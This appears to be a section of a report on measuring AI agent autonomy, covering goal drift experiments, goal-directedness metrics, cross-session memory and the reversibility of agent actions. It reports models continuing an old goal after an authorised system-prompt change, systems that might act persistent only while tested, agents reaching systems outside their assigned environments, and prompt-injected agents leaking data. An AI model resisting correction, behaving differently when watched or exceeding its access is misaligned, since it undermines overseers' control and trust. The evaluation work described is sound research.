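Published scales score different aspects of how an agent handles goals. Boddy and Joseph define goal persistence mainly as trying again after failure. They treat it as separable from independence, and suggest that agents in critical infrastructure could combine high persistence with little freedom to operate alone. Presgraves's goal formation covers only goals the agent sets itself. Lassiter and Bent define goal-directed behaviour as forming, understanding and achieving objectives, which combines whether an agent sets its own goals with whether it achieves them. Wang and colleagues give credit for setting sub-goals, and Chojecki scores the depth of an agent's planning,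 but an agent can plan deeply without sticking to its plan.

Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, group formulating and sustaining objectives under one heading and judge current agents weak at both. Their judgment is better supported for formulating goals, since agents still mostly get their goals from people. But experiments have found agents that hold an assigned goal through very long runs.

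### Measuring drift from an assigned goal

In most behavioural tests of persistence, an evaluator gives the agent a goal, records how it behaves undisturbed, then adds obstacles or competing demands and measures how far its behaviour departs from the goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this departure goal drift and measure it in a simulated stock market.

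The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm. Its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives at the start, sets its goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks fall into two groups, so investing for one goal works against the other. At each step, which represents a quarter of a year, the agent sees new prices and uses its tools to trade.

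The pressure test lasts 30 steps. During it, the agent receives distracting technical questions, as well as emails and news stories that favour the other goal. If it gives in, it receives stories that praise the new strategy. No message directly tells it to change its goal.

In the goal-switching test, the system prompt requires the agent to pursue the other goal first, as a temporary means. For instance, the agent might have to make profits until the fund reaches a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The agent has to notice for itself when to switch back. The temporary phase lasts up to 64 steps, and only the 10 steps after it count towards the score.

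Arike and colleagues compute two scores, both relative to an undisturbed baseline run:

drift through actions = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

drift through inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline)

Here, φ is the share of its budget that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio still in stocks it should have sold. Negative results count as zero. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure has drifted by 0.2. Subtracting the baseline removes some of the effect of ordinary incompetence, because an agent that misreads emissions data will buy some wrong stocks in both runs.

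The experiments covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each set-up. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted under pressure. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. With the profit goal, the stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more (above 0.9) than the two smaller models (0.5 to 0.6).

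Drift under pressure nearly disappeared when a few added sentences told the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal. The same agent can therefore score low or high on persistence depending on how firmly its instructions are worded, so a persistence score needs to be reported with the prompt.

Goal switching was harder, even with the firmer wording. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least. After 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), it showed only slight drift through inaction and no drift through actions in any of 240 runs. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones, so a test that counted only wrong actions would have missed much of the drift.

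The length of the history does not seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of equal length, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, agents drifted more as the number of such replies grew. This suggests agents copy the pattern of their past actions, which would explain why they have trouble changing course after 32 quarters of buying for profit. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

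### Drift inherited from another agent

Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models because it was already too easy for the best one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with the newer models GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. All of them had essentially zero drift over 30 steps of pressure.

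A harder version of the test had each model take over from a weaker one. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted from the goal, then a newer model continued from that history for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning Gemini usually continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude typically identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the goal. In a variant with goal switching and a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others spent new money correctly but kept the existing stocks.

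A persistence score measured from a fresh start can therefore be much too high for an agent that takes over someone else's work. The score would be especially misleading when a cheap agent starts a task and a stronger one finishes it.

Menon and colleagues also changed the drift score. They compute it at each step from the money in stocks that fit the goal (S), the money in stocks that do not (M), and the total budget (B):

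drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/B

If the whole budget is in stocks, the newer score is the share in the wrong ones, so an agent with 30% in the wrong stocks scores 0.3. An agent that buys the wrong stocks for five quarters and then moves its whole budget into the right ones returns to zero. The older score for actions adds up purchases over the whole phase, so those five quarters still count. The newer score is better for checking whether an agent recovers, and the older one for estimating how much harm it did along the way.

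Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-mini did not fully return to the goal under a looser prompt, but it consistently did when the prompt required it to use the whole budget, including stocks already in the portfolio, for the goal.

A model's tendency to follow the system prompt over a contradictory user message was a poor predictor of goal drift. The GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so the next most often. Yet Qwen3-235B drifted in several other tests, while the Gemini models, which mostly followed the user message, kept to their goals better.

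The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a queue. Drift was the number of patients in the wrong order divided by the maximum possible. In the pressure test, every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than trading, though they ran only five variations of each experiment.

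### The Functional Intentionality Test

Drift scores are continuous, but regulators and buyers often want discrete levels. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test (FIT) that rates a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, which courts and philosophers have long used to infer intent from what people do. Only purpose and temporal commitment concern persistence. The paper does not claim that the system is conscious.

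| Level | Purpose | Temporal commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No goal; only reacts | Abandons tasks immediately |
| 1 | Can restate a goal but is easy to redirect | Persists for 2 or 3 steps |
| 2 | Keeps a goal within one context or for a short time | Reliably keeps up tasks of medium length |
| 3 | Keeps a goal through distractors or moderate disturbance | Keeps long-term plans through mild disturbance |
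| 4 | Forms lasting policies that carry over to other contexts | Withstands hostile or very noisy disturbance |

To rate purpose in FIT, an evaluator makes the goal ambiguous or tries to redirect the system, then checks whether it returns to the original objective. To rate temporal commitment, the evaluator interrupts a long task and checks whether the system resumes it. Self-set goals are rated under volition, which ranges from complete dependence on prompts to sustained self-directed activity. FIT therefore separates persistence from initiative, unlike several of the other schemes.

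The two persistence ratings overlap, however. An agent that returns to its plan after a distraction shows evidence for level 3 on both, and because the overall FIT score is a plain average of the five ratings, the same behaviour can count twice. The levels are also vague about conditions, and FIT has no rule for choosing a level when an agent's behaviour varies between them. Qwen3-235B's near-zero drift under ordinary pressure would suggest level 3 for purpose, but its behaviour after taking over from a weaker agent looks more like level 1 or 2.

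Chiappetta and Mahari call FIT a proposal rather than a validated benchmark. They have not yet shown that different raters would agree, and they warn that a system could imitate persistent behaviour during the test without keeping it up once in use.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

These tests assume that an evaluator can tell which actions serve the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general definition, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict an agent's actions from a goal than by random guessing.

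The calculation begins with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the supposed goal. It then constructs a family of imaginary agents that pursue this goal with different levels of skill. For a single decision, each imaginary agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it becomes more certain to pick the best action. ("Maximum entropy" means that each imaginary agent is as random as its level of success allows, which avoids building in other assumptions.) MEG uses the imaginary agent that best predicts the real one:

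MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log p(β, action) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here, p(β, action) is the probability that the imaginary agent gives to the action the real agent took, n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over decisions, and E is the average over the real agent's behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if not. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor is the imaginary mouse that also does so 80% of the time, which has β = log 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gets log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that picks at random scores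 0.

Two features of MEG would cause problems in an autonomy index. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its movements just as well (with a negative β). MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to any agent that does worse than random. The maximum score also rises with the number and size of decisions, so ten choices by the 80% mouse would add up to 1.9. An evaluator could divide the score by the maximum, which gives this mouse 0.28 however many choices it makes.

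MEG describes a stretch of behaviour, so measuring persistence requires comparing an early stretch with a later one. If the assigned goal predicts the later actions less well, the agent may have switched to another goal or become erratic. A second version of MEG could help distinguish these cases, because it searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's actions. If that score stays high while the score for the assigned goal drops, the agent has probably switched goals.

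MacDermott and colleagues found an exception in a small grid world. They enlarged the target area from one square to four and measured an agent that always acted optimally. Its score for the assigned goal fell as the goal became easier, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The second version of the score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, which a narrower goal predicted well. The agent pursued the assigned goal throughout, but its scores showed the same pattern as a change of goal. The comparison therefore only works if the task is equally hard in both stretches.

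The choice of outcomes matters even more. With flexible enough utility functions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so computing MEG for a language model with respect to the text it writes would be uninformative. The method also requires running other policies in the same environment, and may be too slow when that environment is large. For now, it is more useful for defining goal-directedness precisely than for scoring real agents.

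### When an agent cannot do the task

The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might sometimes lose interest, or it might have a poor sense of smell. Its MEG is 0.19 in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what an agent achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

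R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best average result possible with the agent's abilities. With the same utilities as before, the mouse averages 0.6 and random movement averages 0. If the mouse can always smell where the cheese is, R* is 1 and the mouse's score is 0.6. If its nose is right only 80% of the time, R* is 0.6 and the mouse's score is 1, because no mouse with that sense of smell could average more.

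Nobody can observe R* directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into parts. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contains random error. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. They estimate R* from the towers this agent builds.

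Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Most could estimate heights reasonably well when that was the whole task, but they often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little.

Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence after failure directly. A model tries to build a tower of 15 blocks, the tower collapses at a preset height, and the model chooses whether to start again or give up. The number of attempts is a natural score, but it could reward a model that is stuck repeating itself. The researchers acknowledge this problem for another of their scores, the number of times a model measures a block. They also excluded runs that went on too long, usually past about 100 steps.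 Such runs were rare with the larger models, but a test of persistence should keep them, because they may include agents that strayed from the task.

Later work found a modest effect of distraction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a target square. It chose good moves less often when the grids were larger and had more walls. Difficulty explains this better than weakening commitment to the goal, because rotating or mirroring a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference.

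They then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the target in 71% of runs in these grids, compared with 76% in the same grids without a key.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activations to reconstruct a rough map of where it and the target were. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. Probes like these could help distinguish incapacity from a loss of the goal. If an agent heads straight for the wrong square because its map puts the target there, it has made a mistake but is still pursuing its goal. So far, the evidence comes from one fairly small model in a simple world.

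### When someone rightly changes the goal

An agent can also score well on persistence by ignoring people who are entitled to correct it. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make the goal cutting emissions, and observed it for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. The researchers could not tell whether the models that kept pursuing profit had missed the change or disregarded it.

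Qwen3-235B would look extremely persistent in this experiment if measured against the original goal, but it readily adopted a weaker agent's drift away from that goal. Both results make sense if the model mostly continues whatever its history contains, so a high persistence score may reflect that tendency more than commitment to the goal.

In the emergency room scenario, the pressure to drift included messages from the hospital's administration and the deaths of patients in the queue, which pushed the agent to treat the sickest first. An agent with zero drift put insured patients ahead of sicker uninsured ones. Most people would want it to drift, or at least to stop and ask. If the administration had authority over the queue, following its messages would not be drift. Before scoring an agent, an evaluator has to decide who may change its goal.

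Goal persistence would be easier to measure if each goal came with a written condition for when it should end. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an intention as a target with a priority, a set of permitted behaviours, and conditions for when it stays in force and when it ends. For example, a coding agent might be told to keep working on a bug until the tests pass or the project's maintainer closes the ticket. An evaluator could then measure how often the agent continues while the goal is in force and how often it stops once the goal has ended. An agent that nothing can stop would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while an agent that obeys every new message, whoever sent it, would score close to 0 on the first and close to 1 on the second.

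An autonomy index could reasonably score an agent higher for resisting correction, since resistance can be defined as a form of autonomy. But a buyer might then read a high score as a sign of reliability, when a regulator should treat it as a warning. Reporting both rates avoids this confusion.

### Scores for the two example agents

Agent A and Agent B are scored on this dimension using hypothetical trials. In each trial, an evaluator assigns a goal, puts the agent through 30 distracting steps, and checks whether it is still working on the goal. None of the distractions comes from anyone with authority to change the goal. Agent A forgets between sessions, but this does not lower its score because each trial fits within one session. Agent A is still working on the goal in 16 of 20 trials and Agent B in 10 of 20, so they score 0.8 and 0.5.

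The number of steps in the test is as arbitrary as the cap on uninterrupted actions. If each agent has a constant chance of losing its goal at every step, a 10-step test would give scores of 0.93 and 0.79, and a 60-step test would give 0.64 and 0.25. Agent B runs for weeks, so even the longer test may overstate how well it keeps its goal.

Comparing the scores this way also requires assuming that both agents stay on the goal in all 20 trials when nothing distracts them. Suppose that Agent B stayed on the goal in only 12 of 20 undisturbed trials because the task was too hard for it. Distraction would then account for only 2 of its failures, and its score relative to its ability would be 10/12, or 0.83, slightly above Agent A's. The scores are also imprecise because there are only 20 trials. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.58 to 0.92 for Agent A and 0.30 to 0.70 for Agent B.

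## Cross-session memory: what survives when a session ends

The trials of goal persistence each fit within one session, so they don't measure what an agent retains after a session ends. A session is a stretch of work during which the harness keeps one running history of messages and tool results for the model. When the session ends, the harness normally drops that history, so anything the agent carries forward must be stored elsewhere.

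### Where an agent's state can live

An agent's state is whatever remains of its past that could affect what it does later. It can live in four places.

| Place | What it holds | After the session ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model learned in training | Stays, but is the same for every user |
| Context window | The text the model can read at one time, including the session's history | Disappears unless the harness copies it into the next session |
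| Memory store kept by the harness | Notes, summaries or a searchable record of past sessions | Stays until someone deletes it |
| Outside world | Files, tickets, calendar entries | Stays, whether or not the agent looks at it again |

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers have moved agents' knowledge from the weights to the context window and then to the harness.

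In *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), an agent's state includes memories, cached credentials, permissions, open commitments and even a partly completed purchase. The paper calls an agent "always-on" if state from earlier interactions shapes what the agent does now, even if it runs for only a few minutes a week.

An agent with no memory feature can therefore still carry state from one session to the next. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug and leaves a comment in the code explaining why the obvious fix fails. The next session starts with an empty history, but the agent opens the file, reads the comment and avoids the obvious fix. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Memorix*, treat such leftovers as memory, along with the rule files that developers keep in a repository and the documentation that agents consult. A buyer who checked only the product's feature list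 would miss this kind of memory. How much an agent can leave behind depends on its permission to change files.

### Storage, recall and use

A memory score can mean that storage exists, that the agent recalls what is stored, or that recall changes what the agent does. An inspector can check for storage by looking for the file or database. Testing recall requires questioning the agent about earlier sessions, and testing the effect on behaviour requires comparing it with an agent that lacks the information.

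An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much these three can differ. They set nine tasks that each depended on one rule in a rule file, delivered the file in several ways, and ran each combination four times. Claude Code automatically loads a file named CLAUDE.md but ignores one named AGENTS.md. For three of the rules, it complied in all 12 runs when the file was named CLAUDE.md and in none when it was named AGENTS.md, although the same rules were on the disk both times.

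Agents did not always follow the rules in the file, even when it was loaded. One rule was worded as taking priority over the others, and no agent followed it in any run. When the model never saw the file, it still complied with two of the rules every time. An evaluator who only watched the agent's behaviour would have wrongly attributed that compliance to memory.

An agent can also ignore information it has already seen. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate memory agent that watches the main agent and inserts reminders. It reports that the reminders helped mostly when they brought back a specific fact just as the main agent was about to ignore it. In one case, the fact was an airline policy that ruled out changing a basic-economy ticket.

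Experiments can also separate storage from recall. *Use and Disuse* (2026) compares two versions of an agent with identical stored memories, one of which lacks the tool for looking them up. An inspector who looked only at the storage would rate them equally.

### The ablation test

An evaluator can test whether memory changes an agent's behaviour by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and repeats the test. The agent does the same task with its memory store intact and with it emptied, while the model, tools and instructions stay the same. The difference in results is the effect of the stored information.

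The clearest example so far comes from *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), which placed 13 agents, built on Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task, only a general instruction to be curious. Every hour for 30 hours, the harness cleared the session and reset the island. Only the agents' workspace files survived, so an agent could not carry anything forward by arranging the blocks.

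Cloos and colleagues then gave four one-hour tasks to these agents and to 13 identical agents whose memory files contained only the blank template. In one task, the agents had to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but a hard throw of the rock creates more. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the 13 new ones. In another task, the experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. In a third, building the tallest tower, the groups did about equally well, perhaps because an agent can learn what it needs within the hour.

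Erasing single memories gave more precise results. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other three tasks did not change. Another agent's notes included the false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after that belief was erased. The researchers tested only three hand-picked agents this way, with five runs per task, so the size of these effects may not be typical. But the experiment is good evidence that specific sentences in an agent's files affected how it behaved.

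The false belief raises a problem for scoring. If memory is scored by how much it improves performance, an agent misled by its memory gets zero or less, even though its past strongly affects what it does. Zhang and colleagues found a large effect of this kind with documentation. Agents passed 71.1% of tasks using the software library Torch when given no documents, but only 37.8% when given documents for the wrong version. An autonomy index should report how much memory changes behaviour separately from whether the change helps.

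An agent that does better with a memory than without it may be relying on superficial cues in the text. To check for this, *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third condition, in which the model gets an altered copy of the memory. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes related robot tests that keep, swap or remove stored traces. It treats a change in action as only the first thing to establish. If a robot turns left with its own memory and right with another robot's, its memory affects its actions, but one of the turns may still be wrong.

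The evaluator also has to clear every place where the agent could have stored state. Agent A has no memory store, so an ablation that left its repository untouched would show no effect, even if the agent relied on comments it had written there.

### Benchmarks that span several sessions

Most memory benchmarks test whether an agent can answer questions about a long conversation, and current systems come close to full marks on some of them. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 701 tasks in which the agent must act on what it remembers. Each task has about seven subtasks on average, in separate sessions, and later subtasks depend on earlier ones.

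In one shopping task, the agent buys a television, then a compact soundbar, then a wall mount. Under the rules for the mount, compact soundbars go with articulating mounts, not low-profile ones. An agent with its full history in the prompt chose correctly. Another agent searched its records, failed to retrieve the soundbar purchase, and bought a low-profile mount.

Agents fully completed 9% to 20% of tasks, averaged over five kinds of task. Agents with dedicated memory systems managed 12% to 14%, no better than the 16% that the same model reached with its full history in the prompt. No agent completed a group travel plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model He and colleagues tried, did slightly better but showed the same pattern. Models have improved considerably since, so these rates probably no longer describe the best agents.

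Memory also only partly explains the low scores. He et al. gave agents the correct results of all earlier subtasks, along with short descriptions of how to reach them. Success rose from 26% to 42% on the mathematics tasks, but only from 1% to just under 3% on shopping. An agent that fails 97% of the time with nearly perfect notes has some other problem. A raw MemoryArena score would therefore be a poor indicator for this dimension, and the gain from better notes is more informative.

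Comparing an agent with and without memory on the same tasks avoids much of this problem. On coding tasks linked to earlier work in the same projects, Zhang and colleagues report that an agent solved 44.4% without memory, 59.6% with the best existing memory system and 64.6% with their own. Because they were testing their own product, the 15-point gain from someone else's system is the safer figure.

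Benchmarks where agents depend on their own notes are still rare. *Harness the Memory* (2026), a broad comparison of memory systems, included none in its main suite and used MemoryArena as a supplement. The newer benchmark in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) covers dependencies that span months. Of its 360 tasks that require action, 303 need the agent to remember both facts about the user and how to do something. The benchmark scores memory separately from execution.

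### The AAI-Index memory score

Chojecki turns memory into a number by combining how fast performance decays with how well the agent retrieves facts. The evaluator tests the agent after growing delays and fits a curve to the results:

q(Δ) = q₀ × exp(−λΔ)

Here, q is the quality of the agent's work after a delay of Δ days, q₀ is its quality with no delay, and λ is the decay rate. The half-life, the time it takes for quality to fall by half, is ln 2/λ. The evaluator also chooses the shortest half-life that would be tolerable, which fixes a tolerated decay rate, λmax. The raw memory score is then

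½ × [exp(−λ/λmax) + recall]

where recall is the share of relevant facts that appear among the first K results when the agent searches its records.

Suppose the shortest tolerable half-life is 7 days. An agent whose quality falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in 7 days decays at exactly the tolerated rate, so the first term is exp(−1), or 0.37. If a second agent takes 14 days to fall by the same amount, its decay rate is half as high and the term is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. With recall of 0.8, the second agent scores (0.61 + 0.8)/2, or about 0.70. If the anchors are 0 and 1, that just meets the memory threshold for AAI-3, which Chojecki nicknames "Baby AGI". AAI-3 also requires memory of a project over at least 30 days. With the same recall, an agent would need a half-life of about 66 days to reach the AAI-4 threshold of 0.85.

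The formula averages its two terms, so good search can offset rapid forgetting in the score. An agent with perfect recall and a half-life of one day scores 0.50, which meets the AAI-2 memory threshold, even though its work gets much worse overnight.

More seriously, an agent with no memory can get full marks on the decay term. If a task doesn't require memory, the agent does equally well after a day and after a month, so its decay rate is zero. The ablation test can correct this. Suppose an agent's quality falls from 0.8 to 0.6 over 14 days, but it would score 0.4 with an empty store. Memory's contribution has halved, from 0.4 to 0.2. With a tolerable half-life of 14 days, the decay term should be 0.37, but a curve fitted to the uncorrected scores gives 0.66. The memory axis needs ablations as much as the self-revision axis, for which Chojecki already requires them.

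Measuring delay in days is also questionable for software, because stored files don't fade with time. An agent is more likely to lose track of a fact because there are hundreds of newer notes, or because the project has changed and the note is now wrong. Cloos and colleagues found that their agents' memory files grew steadily and that the agents rarely deleted anything. Two weeks of idleness might therefore affect recall less than one busy afternoon, so an evaluator should report the number of sessions between tests as well as the number of days.

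### Levels of temporal persistence

Presgraves uses levels instead of a formula. The Autonomous Agency Scale rates temporal persistence as follows.

| Level | Temporal persistence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No capability |
| 1 | Keeps context only within one continuous session |
| 2 | Retrieves data from earlier sessions through fixed database queries |
| 3 | Combines and prioritises memories over time and uses them in current behaviour |
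| 4 | Keeps a continuous, evolving identity across sessions |
| 5 | Merges long-term memory into an identity that it modifies itself |

The first levels measure memory, but the last measures identity, which is a different subject. An agent that could look up every fact from ten years of work would stay at Level 2 if it used fixed queries, while a companion program that retains little information but has a consistent personality might reach Level 4.

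Presgraves puts ChatGPT and Siri at Level 2 and Claude Code at Level 1 while a user is engaged with them. Claude Code's rating seems too low, since the product loads a rule file at the start of each session and can write to that file, though perhaps a file does not count as a database. The agents on the island, which were Claude Code with a few note files and a program to keep it running, arguably reached Level 3, because they built on their notes from one hour to the next. Presgraves excludes third-party additions like these, so the rating describes the product as sold, and a given customer's setup may merit a much higher one.

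### Whether memory is part of autonomy

Presgraves classifies memory as one of seven parts of agency, while Chojecki gives it its own axis, next to Autonomy, in an index of overall capability.

One argument for treating memory as part of autonomy is that stored information can replace a person's current decision. Ding and colleagues give two examples: a stored preference that silently sets the details of an action, and a saved credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. In both cases, an agent without memory would have to ask the user again.

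The counterargument is that memory only makes tasks easier. Zhou and colleagues compare an agent's memory to a shopping list, which replaces the problem of recalling items with the easier one of recognising them, without improving the shopper's own memory. They are writing about reliability, not autonomy, but on this view a memory store is a tool like any other. A nightly backup script can run for years without anyone's help or any record of earlier runs, and an assistant with perfect records may still need approval for every step.

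If autonomy means acting without people, memory is better seen as a means to autonomy than as part of it. If memory lets an agent work with fewer prompts and approvals, the score for human independence already includes that benefit, and a separate memory score counts it twice. An evaluator could test this by clearing an agent's memory and measuring how much more often people have to intervene. The island experiment cannot show whether memory reduces intervention, because it involved no people.

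Memory is still worth measuring, even if it is a weak indicator of an agent's autonomy. Ding and colleagues point out that a malicious instruction, once stored, can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Someone responsible for an agent needs to know how long such an instruction could persist.

### Scores for the two example agents

The indicator for the example agents is simple recall. In this invented test, an evaluator makes sure that each agent comes across 20 facts during its work, such as the name of an unreliable test or the usual load on a server. A week later, the evaluator starts a new session and asks the agent about them. Agent B runs for weeks, so the evaluator has to restart it first, because the facts might otherwise still be in its context window.

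Agent A recalls 2 of the 20 facts and scores 0.1. It has no memory store, but it had written those two facts into a file in the repository. Agent B recalls 12 and scores 0.6. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.03 to 0.30 and 0.39 to 0.78, so 20 facts are enough to distinguish the two agents.

The delay affects only Agent B's score. Agent A loses everything outside its files as soon as a session ends, so it would also score 0.1 after an hour. If Agent B starts with perfect recall and loses a constant fraction of it each day, it would score 0.93 after a day and 0.11 after 30 days, almost the same as Agent A.

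## Environmental coupling: what an agent can change outside itself

Agent A could recall two facts after a week only because it had written them into the repository. It had write access, which is permission to change external state such as files, accounts, messages or money. Environmental coupling includes both write access and the environment's influence on the agent. For example, a failing test in a repository changes what a coding agent does next.

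### From reading to irreversible action

At the lowest level of environmental coupling, an agent changes nothing outside itself. *Revisable by Design*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes an agent's context from the state of the world. A developer can always roll back the context by deleting its latest part, but whether anyone can roll back the world depends on the action. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, renaming it is easy to reverse, and some actions are impossible or impractical to undo.

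*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides the same range into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What undoing the action takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
| R1 | Restoring the exact earlier state | Committing a change to a code repository | Act, then notify |
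| R2 | A further action at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4 | Impossible | Sending content to outsiders | Never act alone |

A change counts as R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever wants to restore it has the authority to do so without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A message to a customer is therefore R4, even if the agent can delete it a minute later. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a company that sends a supplier an offer and then withdraws it. If the supplier has already acted on the offer, withdrawing it doesn't undo what the supplier did.

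The class also depends on what has happened since the action. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool commit a change to a repository, then successfully undid it with the documented command. When another contributor had committed something in the meantime, the same command removed that contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. With ordinary files, restoring a saved copy erased a later edit to a different paragraph in all four tests, while a tool that merged the versions kept the edit. They chose these cases to probe specific claims, so the results don't show how often undoing fails in practice, but they do show that a tool's name isn't enough to determine the class.

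Even reading a web page can have an effect outside the agent, because the request can carry private data in its address. Waghmare and Sufi checked approval rules against recordings of agents that other researchers had attacked with planted instructions. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule requiring approval for every write would have paused 18 of those actions. Their own rule, which also required approval for web requests once the agent had read any data, would have paused all 29. It would have paused the other 11 only because it treated web requests as possible leaks. A measure of coupling that scores web access as zero would leave out this risk.

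Reversibility alone doesn't determine how serious an action is, so some schemes grade consequences as well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the actions of agents in finance into twelve classes. Drafting a memo for a person is fully reversible, placing a trade that can still be canceled is partially reversible, and wiring money is irreversible. The top class is creating other agents or granting them credentials, which the scheme labels "amplifying" instead of placing it on the reversibility scale. Deleting a helper agent is easy, but doesn't necessarily undo what it has already done.

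### Access granted, access used and effect achieved

An agent might have permission to use forty tools, call six of them in a month, and make only two lasting changes to its environment. All three numbers describe its environmental coupling, and each requires different evidence.

An evaluator can find the access granted to an agent in its configuration, or estimate its potential impact from its source code. This is the easiest of the three to measure and the only one available before anyone runs the agent. But a list of permissions can understate coupling. In several tests in 2026, agents reached systems outside the environment that their evaluators had assigned them. A list for one agent also leaves out what several agents can do together. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends testing for such combinations across the whole system, because they can add abilities that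 no single agent has.

Logs record the access an agent has used, but they can be wrong about the effect of using it. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that pays an invoice and never receives confirmation. The payment has gone through, but the software around the agent has no record of this and sends it again. The log now contains one payment with an unknown outcome and one success, while the bank has made two payments, so the evaluator has to check with the bank to measure the effect.

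An agent's calls can also succeed individually and still produce a bad overall result. In another of their examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a flight for €900 and a hotel for €700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the €1,600 total exceeds the budget, so the agent cancels the trip. The hotel refunds the money, but the flight is non-refundable. A count of calls would include two bookings and two cancellation attempts but not the lasting loss of €900.

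### How many agent tools can write

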